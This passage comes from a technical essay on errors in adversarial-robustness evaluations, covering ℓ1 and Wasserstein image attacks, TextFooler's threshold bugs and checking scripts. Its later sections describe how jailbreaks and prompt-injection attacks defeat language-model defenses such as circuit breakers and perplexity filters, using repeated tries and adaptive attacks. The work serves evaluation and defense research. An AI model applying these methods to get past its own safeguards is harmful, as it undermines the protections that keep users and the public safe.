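The first three models lost 3 to 7 points. With 1,000 images the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the original papers may have used other images, so the smallest of these drops could be partly chance. The comparison with SLIDE is more reliable because both attacks used the same images. The new attack gained 3.2 to 6.3 points over SLIDE on all five models. That gain is the combined effect of the projection, the new step rules and the extra attacks, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

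The last two models lost 52 and 66 points, but most of that came from SLIDE, an attack that was already available. The original evaluations must have been much weaker than SLIDE, and the projection had little to do with it. Kim and colleagues couldn't share their models for privacy reasons, so Croce and Hein trained a replacement. The figure of 81.2% for the original model is close to the replacement's ordinary accuracy of 81.9%, which suggests that the original attack changed hardly any answers. This comparison is rougher than the others because Croce and Hein could not match the replacement's ordinary accuracy to the original's.

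The figure for Madaan and colleagues also involved a budget error. Their paper gives the budget as 2000/255, or about 7.8, but they told Croce and Hein privately that the 55.0% was for a budget of 12. At a budget of 8, ℓ1 AutoAttack leaves their model with 60.6% robust accuracy. A reader who trusted the printed budget would have concluded that the original evaluation underestimated the model's robustness, when it slightly overestimated it.

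Training against a weak attack can also leave a model vulnerable to stronger ones. Croce and Hein trained a model against ten-step SLIDE. It stayed robust to SLIDE, but its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell to nearly zero partway through training. A model they trained against ℓ1-APGD kept 60.3% accuracy under ℓ1 AutoAttack, the best result at the time. They suspect that SLIDE's examples varied too little in how many pixels they changed, so the step rule may have contributed more to this failure than the projection did.

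### Searching outside the budget first

ℓ1-APGD deliberately exceeds its budget for more than half of its run. It spends 30% of its steps at a radius of 3ε, 30% at 2ε and the last 40% at ε. For a budget of 12 and 100 steps, that means 30 steps at 36, 30 steps at 24 and 40 steps at 12. At the start of each new phase, the attack projects its current image onto the smaller allowed set and continues from there.

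The most harmful images usually lie on the edges and corners of the allowed set, and an attack may need many steps to find them. In a larger ball, the same images are in the interior, where the attack can move around them freely. The early phases therefore serve to find a good starting point.

This schedule is legitimate because, unlike the faulty loop in the self-ensemble attack, it ends within ε, and robust accuracy depends only on the image the attack finally submits. Attacks normally keep the image with the highest loss so far. An image from the 3ε phase will often have a higher loss than any image within ε, so the code has to reset this record when the radius shrinks. Croce and Hein plot their attack's results only from step 60 onward for the same reason.

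Their ℓ1 version of Square does something similar within a single step. The original attack creates a change on the surface of the ball and clips it, which worked poorly for ℓ1. The new version triples the proposed change and then projects it exactly.

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to ℓ∞. Its attack runs in intervals of 30 steps. With a budget of 8/255, the limit is 12/255 for the first ten steps and then returns to 8/255, except for one step at 4/255 that pulls the image back towards the original. The next interval starts at 10/255, and the excess over 8/255 keeps halving in later intervals. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to within 8/255 of the original and tests only that copy, so an oversized change never counts as a success.

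On 95 of 105 RobustBench models, this attack reduced accuracy further than AutoAttack did, mostly by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and with far less computation. The wider search contributed little. When Pan and colleagues removed only that part, accuracy on six leading models rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points. Adding it to AutoAttack's PGD component lowered accuracy on two models by 0.03 and 0.05 points. Perhaps the wider search helps ℓ∞ attacks less because their sign steps already take them to the corners of the allowed set.

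The differences are not just luck, however. On one model, the new attack broke 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 random seeds, and it failed on 10 of the 18 every time.

### Measuring how far brightness moves

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed a budget of a different kind. They treat an image's brightness as a mass spread over its pixels, and measure a change by the cheapest way to move that mass from the old arrangement to the new one:

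W(x, z) = min over Π of Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Here Πᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j, Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels, and the plan Π must start from x and end at z. A radius of 0.1 allows an attack to move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, or 5% by two. Shifting a whole picture slightly is a small change by this measure, although it can change individual pixels from black to white.

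Projection is much harder for Wasserstein distance than for ℓ1, because a transport plan for n pixels has n² entries. Wong and colleagues made it fast by adding an entropy term, which favours plans that spread mass over many routes. They pointed out that the result is still within the radius. This is true of the projection, since the method limits the transport cost of its own plan and the real distance can't be more than that. But the real distance can be much less, because a spread-out plan moves mass farther than necessary. The plan can therefore reach the limit on an image that is actually close to the original.

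Two teams examined this work in 2020. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, found problems in both directions.

The original definition was too permissive because it rescales every image to a total mass of 1 before measuring distance, so darkening all pixels by the same factor adds no distance. Hu and colleagues divided all pixel values in the MNIST test set by 30, and a model that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the images. Under the original definition, that model's robust accuracy was therefore at most 14% even at a radius of zero. The published attack never exploited this because it restores the original brightness after each projection, so the flaw undermines the stated threat model but didn't inflate the attack's success. Hu and colleagues fixed the definition by requiring the total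 mass to stay the same.

The attack could also exceed its budget. Its projection can produce pixel values above 1, and the code clipped them, as ℓp attacks do. Clipping never increases an ℓp distance from a valid image, but it can increase a Wasserstein distance. This rarely mattered, since the attack often used less than half of its budget. When Hu and colleagues made the attack stronger but kept the clipping, its images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases.

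Hu and colleagues therefore built the pixel limit into the projection. On an ordinary MNIST model, this change alone weakened the attack slightly, raising the average radius it needed to fool the model from 0.443 to 0.460. Better gradient steps then reduced the radius to 0.135.

Most of the attack's weakness came from its steps, which were small and used only the sign of the gradient. At a radius of about 0.13, the old attack left Wong and colleagues' robust MNIST model with 94% accuracy. Larger steps reduced accuracy to 88%, and also using the full gradient reduced it to 39%.

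| Problem in the earlier Wasserstein work | Direction of the error | Effect on the published results |
|---|---|---|
| Definition ignores total brightness | Allows too much | None, because the attack kept brightness fixed |
| Clipping after the projection | Can leave the budget | Small, because the attack rarely came near the limit |
| Approximate projection | Leaves budget unused | Defenses looked stronger |
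| Small steps along the gradient's sign | Leaves budget unused | Defenses looked stronger |

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, measured the error in the approximate projection. They took two random vectors at a distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection would end at a distance of 0.5. The approximate one ended at 0.267, or at 0.437 with the weakest entropy term that ran without numerical errors. With a radius of 1.0, the vector was already inside the ball and should have stayed at 0.797, but the approximation moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

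This fault is more serious than the one in the ℓ1 attacks, whose projection didn't move points that were already allowed. In the old Wasserstein attack, every projection pulls the image towards the original and can completely undo a small gradient step. Wu and colleagues found that this attack made almost no progress with small steps, which probably explains why larger steps had helped Hu and colleagues.

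Wu and colleagues' exact method searches over transport plans instead of images. As in the ℓ1 case, it comes down to finding one number λ that sets how strongly to penalize cost, and repeatedly halving an interval finds it in about 15 rounds. They also built a second attack on the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs no projection. Their CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.005, which allows an attack to move 0.5% of the mass by one pixel, were as follows:

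| Attack | Accuracy left | Respects the pixel range |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate projection, original setting | 85.7% | No |
| Approximate projection, best setting that ran | 65.6% | No |
| Frank–Wolfe | 3.7% | Yes |
| PGD with exact projection | 3.4% | Yes |
| PGD with exact projection, range ignored | 0.2% | No |

At a radius of 0.005, the new attack reduces accuracy to 3.4%, while the old one reduces it only to 65.6%. The comparison favors the old attack, which had a better setting than its designers used and was allowed to produce invalid pixel values. The new attack also uses different step sizes and searches over transport plans, so the projection may not explain the entire gap. But two quite different new methods agree closely, which suggests that both are near the true value. Wong and colleagues had needed a radius of 0.1, twenty times as large, to reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's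 accuracy to 3%.

The last row of the table shows how much the pixel range matters. An exact attack can't clip pixels to this range, because clipping removes some of the mass and the Wasserstein distance is only defined between images of equal mass. Wu and colleagues instead finish with a slower projection that satisfies both the pixel range and the Wasserstein radius. This makes the most difference on MNIST, where white pixels can't take any more mass. At a radius of 0.1, the model's accuracy under attack is 63.4% with the range enforced and 42.6% without it, so skipping this step would have understated its accuracy by about 21 points.

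### What evaluations use now

Researchers now commonly use APGD for ℓ1 attacks, with the same budget of 12 on CIFAR-10. For example, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it during training. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, tests ten RobustBench models under several norms and finds that models trained for ℓ∞ are consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks. Croce and Hein had seen the same pattern, with one ℓ∞-trained model's accuracy falling from 88.7% to 4.9%. How weak such a model looks depends on the ℓ1 budget, though.

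The older projection is still in use. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) compares APGD, SLIDE and FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest harmful change, and runs SLIDE with its released projection as a baseline. SLIDE succeeded less often than APGD on five of six undefended models, by 3 to 8 percentage points, and more often on the sixth, an ImageNet vision transformer.

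Their main experiment adds a cap on how much any single pixel value may change, and enforces it with an exact projection at every step. Clipping a finished perturbation to the cap instead lowered attack success by up to 88 points, because the attack could not use the removed budget elsewhere. On the vision transformer, a cap of 4/255 raised APGD's success from 63.5% to 67.3%. A cap only shrinks the set of allowed perturbations, so the uncapped attack must have missed harmful changes that were available to it. Even with the right projection, a standard ℓ1 attack can be some way from the best possible result. *AttackBench* (2024), which scores gradient attacks by how close they come to the optimum, likewise found implementation problems that prevent many of them from finding better solutions.

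Recent papers with "Wasserstein" in the title often use the distance to measure something other than how far brightness moves within one image. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) uses it to limit how far an attacker may shift the whole distribution of test images, so the attacker can perturb some images more than others. For one CIFAR-100 model with a nominal ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the strongest attack leaves 39.4% accuracy if the limit applies to every image and 1.9% if it applies only to the average. Neither figure is comparable with the 3.4% that Wu and colleagues reported.

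## Attacks on text: similarity thresholds and the number of tries

If a pixel value rises by 8/255, most people won't notice. Text has no comparable small change, because an attacker can only add, remove or replace whole characters and words, and a reader can always tell two different texts apart. Counting edits is a poor substitute for a limit on pixel changes, because replacing one word can change the meaning, while a good paraphrase can change most of the words and keep it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) illustrate the first problem in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* with a line of Shakespeare in which "a summer's day" becomes "a winter's day".

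For attacks on text, researchers have replaced ε with several other limits. An attack on a text classifier may have to leave most words unchanged, use only close synonyms, or stay above a minimum score for similarity of meaning. Evaluations of large language models often limit only the attacker's steps, queries or tries, and not the text. Code can enforce any of these limits incorrectly, as it can with ε. Apart from such bugs, researchers also disagree about what the limits should be.

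### TextFooler and its similarity threshold

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms until a classifier's output changes. It measures similarity with vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word or a text. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

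TextFooler first deletes each word in turn to find out which ones influence the classifier most. Then it goes through the words in order of influence:

1. It looks up the 50 nearest synonyms and keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word.
2. It drops synonyms that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining synonym into the text and drops it if the similarity of the whole text is below a threshold, which Jin and colleagues also call ε.
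4. If any synonym changes the classifier's answer, it picks the one that leaves the text closest to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

This ε is a minimum, so a larger value means a stricter limit. Jin and colleagues don't give its value in the paper.

On MR, a dataset of short film reviews, the attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six.

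### How people rated the altered texts

Jin and colleagues asked two judges whether the altered texts were similar to the originals, counting "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. The average was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs.

Morris and colleagues showed crowdworkers the original and altered texts and asked how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed a minimum average of 4, but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". BERT then classified the review as negative, which may well be the correct label for the altered text.

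Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the 3.28 rating becomes 0.57, far below Jin and colleagues' 0.91. The two studies used different texts and judges, but the wording of the question probably matters too. Morris and colleagues note that people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs. A grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples.

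Morris and colleagues then used further surveys to find thresholds that matched human judgment. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts, added the grammar checker, and ran TextFooler's search again:

| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1 to 5), before and after | Attack success on BERT, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, long film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
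| Yelp, business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| MR, short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI, sentence pairs | not rated | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MultiNLI, sentence pairs | not rated | 95.1% → 14.8% |

For the three review datasets, the earlier success rates exactly match the rates calculated from Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so they probably come from that paper rather than a new run. This doesn't matter much, because Morris and colleagues also ran TextFooler's search on MR with the original limits, and it succeeded 91.1% of the time.

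A threshold strict enough to remove most bad substitutions also removes some good ones, which an attacker may be able to use, so the new figures don't show that BERT resists 90% of all meaning-preserving changes. Even with an average rating of 4, a fair number of the altered texts may have changed the original meaning.

Loose limits also distorted a comparison between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for their attack than for GeneticAttack, an earlier synonym attack with a stricter word threshold. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits on MR, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. With 1,000 texts, the second difference could easily be chance. GeneticAttack's search also queried the classifier about 3,200 times per text under the loose limits,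 against 77 for the other search. A limit of 100 queries might have put Jin and colleagues' search ahead again.

### What TextFooler's code enforced

The limits in TextFooler's released code differ from those in the paper. The main evidence is in TextAttack, a library that reimplements published attacks, with code comments that record where the original code differs from the papers.

One difference is a missing π. A common way to turn the angle between two vectors into a similarity score is to divide it by π and subtract the result from 1, as TextAttack's *Sentence Encoder Class* does. TextFooler's code left out the division. If c is the cosine similarity of the two texts:

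```
correct formula      similarity = 1 − arccos(c) / π
TextFooler's code    similarity = 1 − arccos(c)
```

The code's threshold was 0.5, so without the division by π, a text passes only if the angle is at most 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees. The correct formula gives a text at that angle a score of 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841, which is the threshold TextAttack uses to reproduce the original behavior.

| How one reads a threshold of 0.5 | Largest angle allowed | Smallest cosine allowed |
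|---|---|---|
| Correct angular formula | 90° | 0 |
| Cosine similarity, as in the paper | 60° | 0.5 |
| Formula in the released code | 28.6° | 0.88 |

The missing π therefore made the limit much stricter, which on its own would have weakened the attack and made the classifiers look more robust. TextFooler's texts differed too much from the originals for other reasons.

The first is the threshold for individual words, which was 0.5 in the code and 0.7 in the paper. Morris and colleagues' results suggest that this threshold matters a lot. When they removed it from their strict version of the attack, the success rate on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the threshold for whole texts instead raised it to 28.7%. They didn't test the step from 0.7 to 0.5 separately.

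The second reason is that the code compares each new text with the one from the previous step, not with the original. The faulty loop of the self-ensemble attack makes the same mistake, and so does the TextFooler paper, which defines a valid example by its similarity to the original but gives pseudocode that checks similarity to the current text. Each replacement can increase the angle from the original by at most 28.6 degrees, so two replacements can reach 57 degrees and three can reach 86, almost a right angle. On MR, the attack changed about three words per review. These sums are only a rough guide, because the code compares a 15-word window around each replacement and the window moves.

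The third reason is that texts shorter than 15 words were almost entirely exempt from the similarity check. SNLI's texts average eight words, and removing the check there changed BERT's accuracy under attack only from 4.0% to 3.6%. Jin and colleagues noticed that the check mattered less for short texts and suggested that their encoder, the network that produces the vectors, was less sensitive to them. The exemption is a simpler explanation, and it also explains how the average similarity on SNLI could be 0.45, below the supposed minimum of 0.5.

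Later attacks inherited some of these details. BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, was based on TextFooler's code. The BAE paper gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8, which allows an angle of 37 degrees, but without the division by π the limit is 11.5 degrees. TextAttack correctly converts the 11.5-degree limit to an angular similarity of 0.936, but then applies that threshold to the plain cosine, which allows 20.6 degrees. A comparison with "BAE" could therefore use any of these three limits.

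### How success grows with repeated tries

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so an attacker who fails can try again with the same input or a variation of it. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

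1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent tries succeeds is 63.4%, and for 1,000 tries it is 99.996%. A defense with a 1% attack success rate may therefore offer almost no protection against an attacker who can try many times.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every request, which is rarely true. Some requests may be easy to get through and others nearly impossible. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the success rates of individual requests. The table shows how much the variation matters when the average p is 1% in every case. The last column uses a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, in which p is close to zero for most requests.

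| Tries | Every request has p = 1% | Half have 2%, half have 0% | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | about 22% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 50.0% | about 37% |

An evaluator who measures only the average for a single try can't tell these cases apart. Extrapolating from 1% could make the risk at 1,000 tries look almost three times as high as it is.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks stronger, and the 2026 paper reports such a reversal. Suppose one attack always works on 10% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 1% chance per try on every request. The first succeeds ten times as often with one try per request, but the second succeeds more often with eleven or more.

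An evaluator can count a request as broken if any one of k tries succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for measuring reliability, which requires all k tries to succeed. If a single try works 90% of the time, ten independent tries give a success rate of nearly 100% under the first rule and 35% under the second. Both rules are reasonable, but a reported success rate means little unless the reader knows which one the evaluator used.

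### Circuit breakers and the twenty responses

A 2024 re-test of circuit breakers, a defense that trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output, shows how much the number of tries can contribute to an attack's success. The original paper, *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), included a test in which the attacker directly changes the numbers that represent the input inside the model, with no limit on the size of the changes, instead of writing text. The attack succeeded on 15.7% of requests for one defended model and 9.6% for another.

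Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these figures suspicious because unlimited attacks of this kind had reached 100% in other fields. They changed the attack's settings and then also checked 20 responses per request:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Changed settings | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Changed settings and 20 responses | 100% | 100% |

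About half of the increase came from changing the attack's settings. The original attack had searched badly within the same budget, so its success rate was too low. The other half came from counting a request as broken if any of the 20 responses was harmful. Allowing 20 tries is a larger budget, and someone who cares only about the first response could reasonably prefer the figures in the middle row.

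More responses also give the automatic judge more chances to make a mistake. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared several judge models with human labels on 2,000 responses. The judge they used wrongly flagged 4% of the responses that people did not count as successful jailbreaks. If such errors were independent, a judge with this error rate would have a 56% chance of flagging at least one of 20 harmless responses. Schwinn and Geisler checked a small sample by hand and found one false alarm, but other responses to the same request were harmful. They also found three harmful responses that their judge had missed, so the 100% success rate is probably not inflated by much.

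They acknowledge that this attack is unrealistically strong against a company's private model, because outsiders can't change its internal numbers. It is more relevant to models that anyone can download.

### A shared limit on fluency and computation

Boreiko and colleagues tried to define a limit for jailbreaks that is closer to an ε. Earlier papers had compared the success rates of attacks that produce gibberish and attacks that produce ordinary sentences as if both followed the same rules. The researchers counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens (words or pieces of words) occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. A prompt breaks their limit if it contains a stretch of eight tokens whose pairs are too rare on average. They set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes, and they counted the arithmetic operations each attack needed.

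The limit stopped the two strongest attacks almost completely when the researchers ran them unchanged. After they adapted the attacks to it, the best one succeeded on an average of 82% of requests across ten models, compared with 89% without the limit. Testing only the original attacks would have suggested that a simple filter solves the problem. The adapted attacks also beat the ones designed to produce natural text, even though the limit weakened those little or not at all.

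A stricter limit would stop more attacks but also reject more ordinary text. When the researchers set the limit to reject 5% of ordinary text, the best attack's success rate rarely exceeded 25% on one older model. The rejection rate also depends on the language. Under the original limit, the filter rejected 0.3% of a set of requests in English and 69% of the same requests in Finnish. A fluent Finnish sentence may be over budget because the collection is mostly English.

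Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses the language model itself to measure how natural a prompt is. The adapted attack reached 62% success against both, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the second filter. If an evaluator had capped computation between those two amounts, the second filter would have looked much better, although it stopped no more attacks without the cap.

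### How much effort an attacker can afford

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should not restrict the attacker's computation in this way. They tested twelve defenses, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or email that a model processes. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Their evaluations often replayed old attacks, much as DeepSec had replayed saved images, or ran general-purpose attacks with little computation. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. They broke one of the twelve, the circuit breaker defense, on every request by changing only the text, so its failure in the 2024 re-test was not due only to the unrealistic access the attacker had there.

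Nasr and colleagues say that a defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors isn't secure in the way that encryption is. This is convincing as an argument about whether the defense works at all, but less so about how many attackers it will stop, since most people who try a jailbreak don't have a cluster. They accept part of this point, saying that detection filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

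They also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defenses. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together succeeded on 100%, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. A task counted as broken if any participant solved it, so the 100% combines all the tries of hundreds of people and doesn't measure how likely a single skilled attacker is to succeed.

The realistic number of tries, k, depends on who is attacking. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer a forbidden question can see each answer and keep trying until one is good enough, so the right measure is whether any of many tries succeeds. Someone who hides instructions in an email may get one try per recipient and never learn whether it worked. Blocking accounts after repeated refusals also lowers k, at least for attackers who can't easily open new accounts. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about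 limits on changes to text. People who download an illegal copy of a document don't care if it was visibly altered to get past a filter, so a rule that changes must not look suspicious would exclude a realistic attack.

None of these choices is an error if the evaluator states it and the code follows it. TextFooler's word-similarity threshold was an error because the paper gave 0.7 and the code used 0.5. Others can dispute the choice of an unlimited computation budget, but it is not an error of this kind.

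Success rates measured under different budgets can't be compared directly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that don't measure the same thing. A 60% success rate in one try looks the same in a table as 60% within 100 tries, but if the tries are independent and all requests are equally hard, the second attack succeeds only 0.9% of the time per try.

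## How to check that perturbations stay inside the budget

The code for the first self-ensemble attack enforced a limit of 8/255 in every round, but the final images still exceeded it many times over. The code never measured the distance between each final image and its original. A short program can do this for any attack, because it needs only the final images and the originals. The same approach works for text, where comparing TextFooler's final texts with the originals would have revealed that its similarity check let changes add up.

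### Separate scripts for attacking and measuring

In their corrected report on the self-ensemble, Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting an evaluation into two scripts. The first runs the attack and saves the final images to disk. The second, which is standalone, loads those images, the original data and the original defense, and only evaluates.

The split helps because attack code holds the original image, the current one and the best one so far, and one wrong variable name can make it measure the perturbation from the wrong image. The code may also hold several versions of the model. Zhang and colleagues' attack replaces CrossMax with a plain average to get useful gradients, and accuracy measured on that stand-in would not be the accuracy of the real defense. Some attacks also exceed the budget on purpose and return to it later, so a check in the middle of the run would raise false alarms.

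The second script should not import the attack's functions for loading images, scaling them or computing distances, because it would then share their bugs. Ideally, a colleague writes it from the paper's description. For an ℓ∞ budget, it could look like this:

```
saved = list of (index i, hash h of the original, changed image a)
eps   = 8/255          typed in from the paper, not read from the attack's settings
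tol   = 0.000001       all values on the 0-to-1 scale

X, Y  = original test images and labels, loaded afresh
model = original defense, loaded afresh, in evaluation mode

stop unless every planned index appears exactly once in saved

for each (i, h, a) in saved:
    stop unless hash(X[i]) = h and a has the same shape as X[i]
    stop unless every value in a is a finite number
    dist[i]  = max |a − X[i]|
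    valid[i] = dist[i] ≤ eps + tol and min(a) ≥ −tol and max(a) ≤ 1 + tol
    final[i] = a if valid[i], otherwise X[i]

print 255 · max(dist), the image where it occurs, and the number of invalid images

repeat 10 times with a new random seed:
    A = share of images with model(a) = Y[i]
    B = share of images with model(final[i]) = Y[i]
print the mean and standard deviation of A and of B
```

For other norms, only the line that computes the distance changes. The script still measures each image separately.

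The hash is a short fingerprint of an image's values. It catches shuffled data, which would otherwise pair an attacked image with the wrong original. *AttackBench* uses hashes for this reason and also computes distances outside the attack's own code. The check on the indices catches an evaluation that drops images on which the attack failed without reporting it, or that counts one successful attack several times.

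The script reports the maximum distance because the budget applies to every image. One image over the limit is a violation even if the average is far below it.

The two accuracies differ only if some images are invalid. A is the accuracy the attack script would have reported. B replaces each invalid image with its original, so the attack can lower B only through changes within the budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) likewise counts an attack as successful only if the model errs and the distance is at most ε.

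New random seeds matter for defenses that use randomness, because an attack can fit its changes to particular draws of the noise. Reusing those draws in the evaluation would then make the defense look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran every evaluation 10 times and reported the mean and standard deviation. For a model without randomness, one run is enough.

### What the script prints for a two-round bug

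An example simulation, small enough to check by hand, uses ten plain grey images with brightness levels of 120, 129, 131, 133, 135, 138, 142, 160, 180 and 200. The correct label for all of them is "light", and the model classifies an image as "light" if its brightness is 128 or higher. It therefore gets the first image wrong even without an attack.

The attack darkens an image by 8 levels and saves the result if the model then errs. It tries again on the images that survived, but the second round starts from the first round's output and also measures the budget from there. If both rounds fail, it saves the original. The two scripts print the following:

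```
ATTACK SCRIPT
round 1: largest change 8.00/255, 4 images broken
round 2: largest change 8.00/255, 2 images broken
robust accuracy: 30.0%

CHECKING SCRIPT
largest change: 16.00/255 (image 6), budget 8.00/255
invalid images: 2 of 10
mean change: 6.40/255
missing values: 0, pixel range 0.471 to 0.784
accuracy on saved images (A): 30.0%
accuracy with invalid images replaced (B): 50.0%
FAILED
```

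The attack script's log looks correct because each round changed its input by only 8 levels. The checking script finds two images, with original levels of 138 and 142, that changed by 16 levels. The mean change, printed only for comparison, is 6.4 levels and would have suggested that the attack hadn't used its full budget. The mean is this low because four of the ten images didn't change at all.

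Here, B is the same as what a corrected attack would achieve, since neither of the two images can reach level 127 with a change of 8. On real images, B is still an upper bound on the robust accuracy of a model without randomness, but it may be too high, because a corrected attack could use its second round to look for harmful changes within the budget and might find some. B quickly shows how much of a result depends on violations, but the attack still needs to be fixed and run again.

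### Rounding, resizing and images that were already wrong

A computer stores most decimal numbers only approximately. In the usual 32-bit format, neighboring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so an attack that adds exactly 8/255 may end up slightly over the limit. The script needs a small tolerance to avoid rejecting such images. Shirian and Vadaei checked the budget, the cap on each pixel and the pixel range for every perturbation in their main comparison, and found excesses of only about 0.00000001. Their tests of the projection used a tolerance of 0.000002.

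The tolerance has to be in the same units as the budget. A tolerance of 0.01 is negligible if pixel values run from 0 to 255, but on the 0-to-1 scale it is 2.55 grey levels, almost a third of the usual budget. The attack script should also save its images as 32-bit numbers, because the 16-bit numbers that many programs use to save memory are up to 0.12 grey levels apart. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images then take up about 120 megabytes, which is small enough to publish with the paper.

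Saving attacked images as ordinary picture files causes larger errors, because these files hold only whole grey levels. Rounding moves each value by up to 0.5/255. What this does to the measured distance depends on the budget:

- With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and originals that also have whole grey levels, rounding can't create a violation. The limits are themselves whole levels, so a value between them rounds to a level that is still allowed.
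- With a budget of 0.031, or 7.9 levels, a value at the limit rounds to a change of 8 levels, and the script reports a small violation.
- If the evaluation resizes its photographs first, the originals no longer have whole levels, and the measured change can reach 8.5.
- Under ℓ2, rounding all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by half a level adds up to a length of 0.11, more than a fifth of the usual budget of 0.5. Under ℓ1, the worst case is 6.0, half the usual budget of 12. Rounding errors usually point in different directions, so the typical effect under ℓ2 is much smaller.

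Some code drops the decimals instead of rounding. A value that the attack lowered from 100 to 91.99999 then becomes 91, a change of 9 levels. Saving in an 8-bit format can also undo an attack. According to the *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, some successful perturbations are too small for 8-bit values to capture. The script should therefore measure distance and accuracy on the same saved images. If the threat model requires the attacker to submit an image file, those images should be the rounded ones.

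Resizing can hide a violation or create a false one. Suppose an attack alternately raises and lowers neighboring pixels by 20 levels. Shrinking the image to half its size averages these changes away, so a measurement taken afterward shows almost no change. If the two scripts resize the original by different methods, even an image that nobody attacked will appear to have changed. Normalization causes similar trouble because it stretches every distance. The perturbation should be measured on the image the attacker submits, before the defense processes it. The self-ensemble, for instance, adds its own noise, so a measurement taken after that step would be meaningless.

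Running both scripts with the attack switched off is a quick test for all of these problems. The largest change should be zero, apart from any deliberate rounding, and accuracy should equal the model's ordinary accuracy.

Images that the model misclassifies before the attack also have to stay in the total. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong before the attack and 450 right under attack, its robust accuracy is 45%, but leaving out the 100 would raise it to 50%. If the defense is randomized, the attack also has to run on these images, because the model may classify them correctly on the next try. Zhang and colleagues attacked every image for this reason, whereas Fort and Lakshminarayanan had skipped those that the model initially got wrong.

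### Checks that already exist

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues published their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and invited others to attack them. The *MNIST Adversarial Examples Challenge* and its CIFAR-10 counterpart both asked participants for a set of changed images. The CIFAR-10 challenge checks these images with a separate 95-line script, *run_attack.py*. The script loads the saved images and stops unless there are 10,000 of them in the right shape, with values from 0 to 255. It then loads the original test set and finds the largest change to any value. If this exceeds ε by more than 0.0001, the script prints that change and the maximum allowed, and doesn't compute accuracy.

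Refusing to give a score is a good rule for a contest, and probably for a paper too, because nobody can then quote the invalid number. But the script has two gaps that anyone who copies it should fix.

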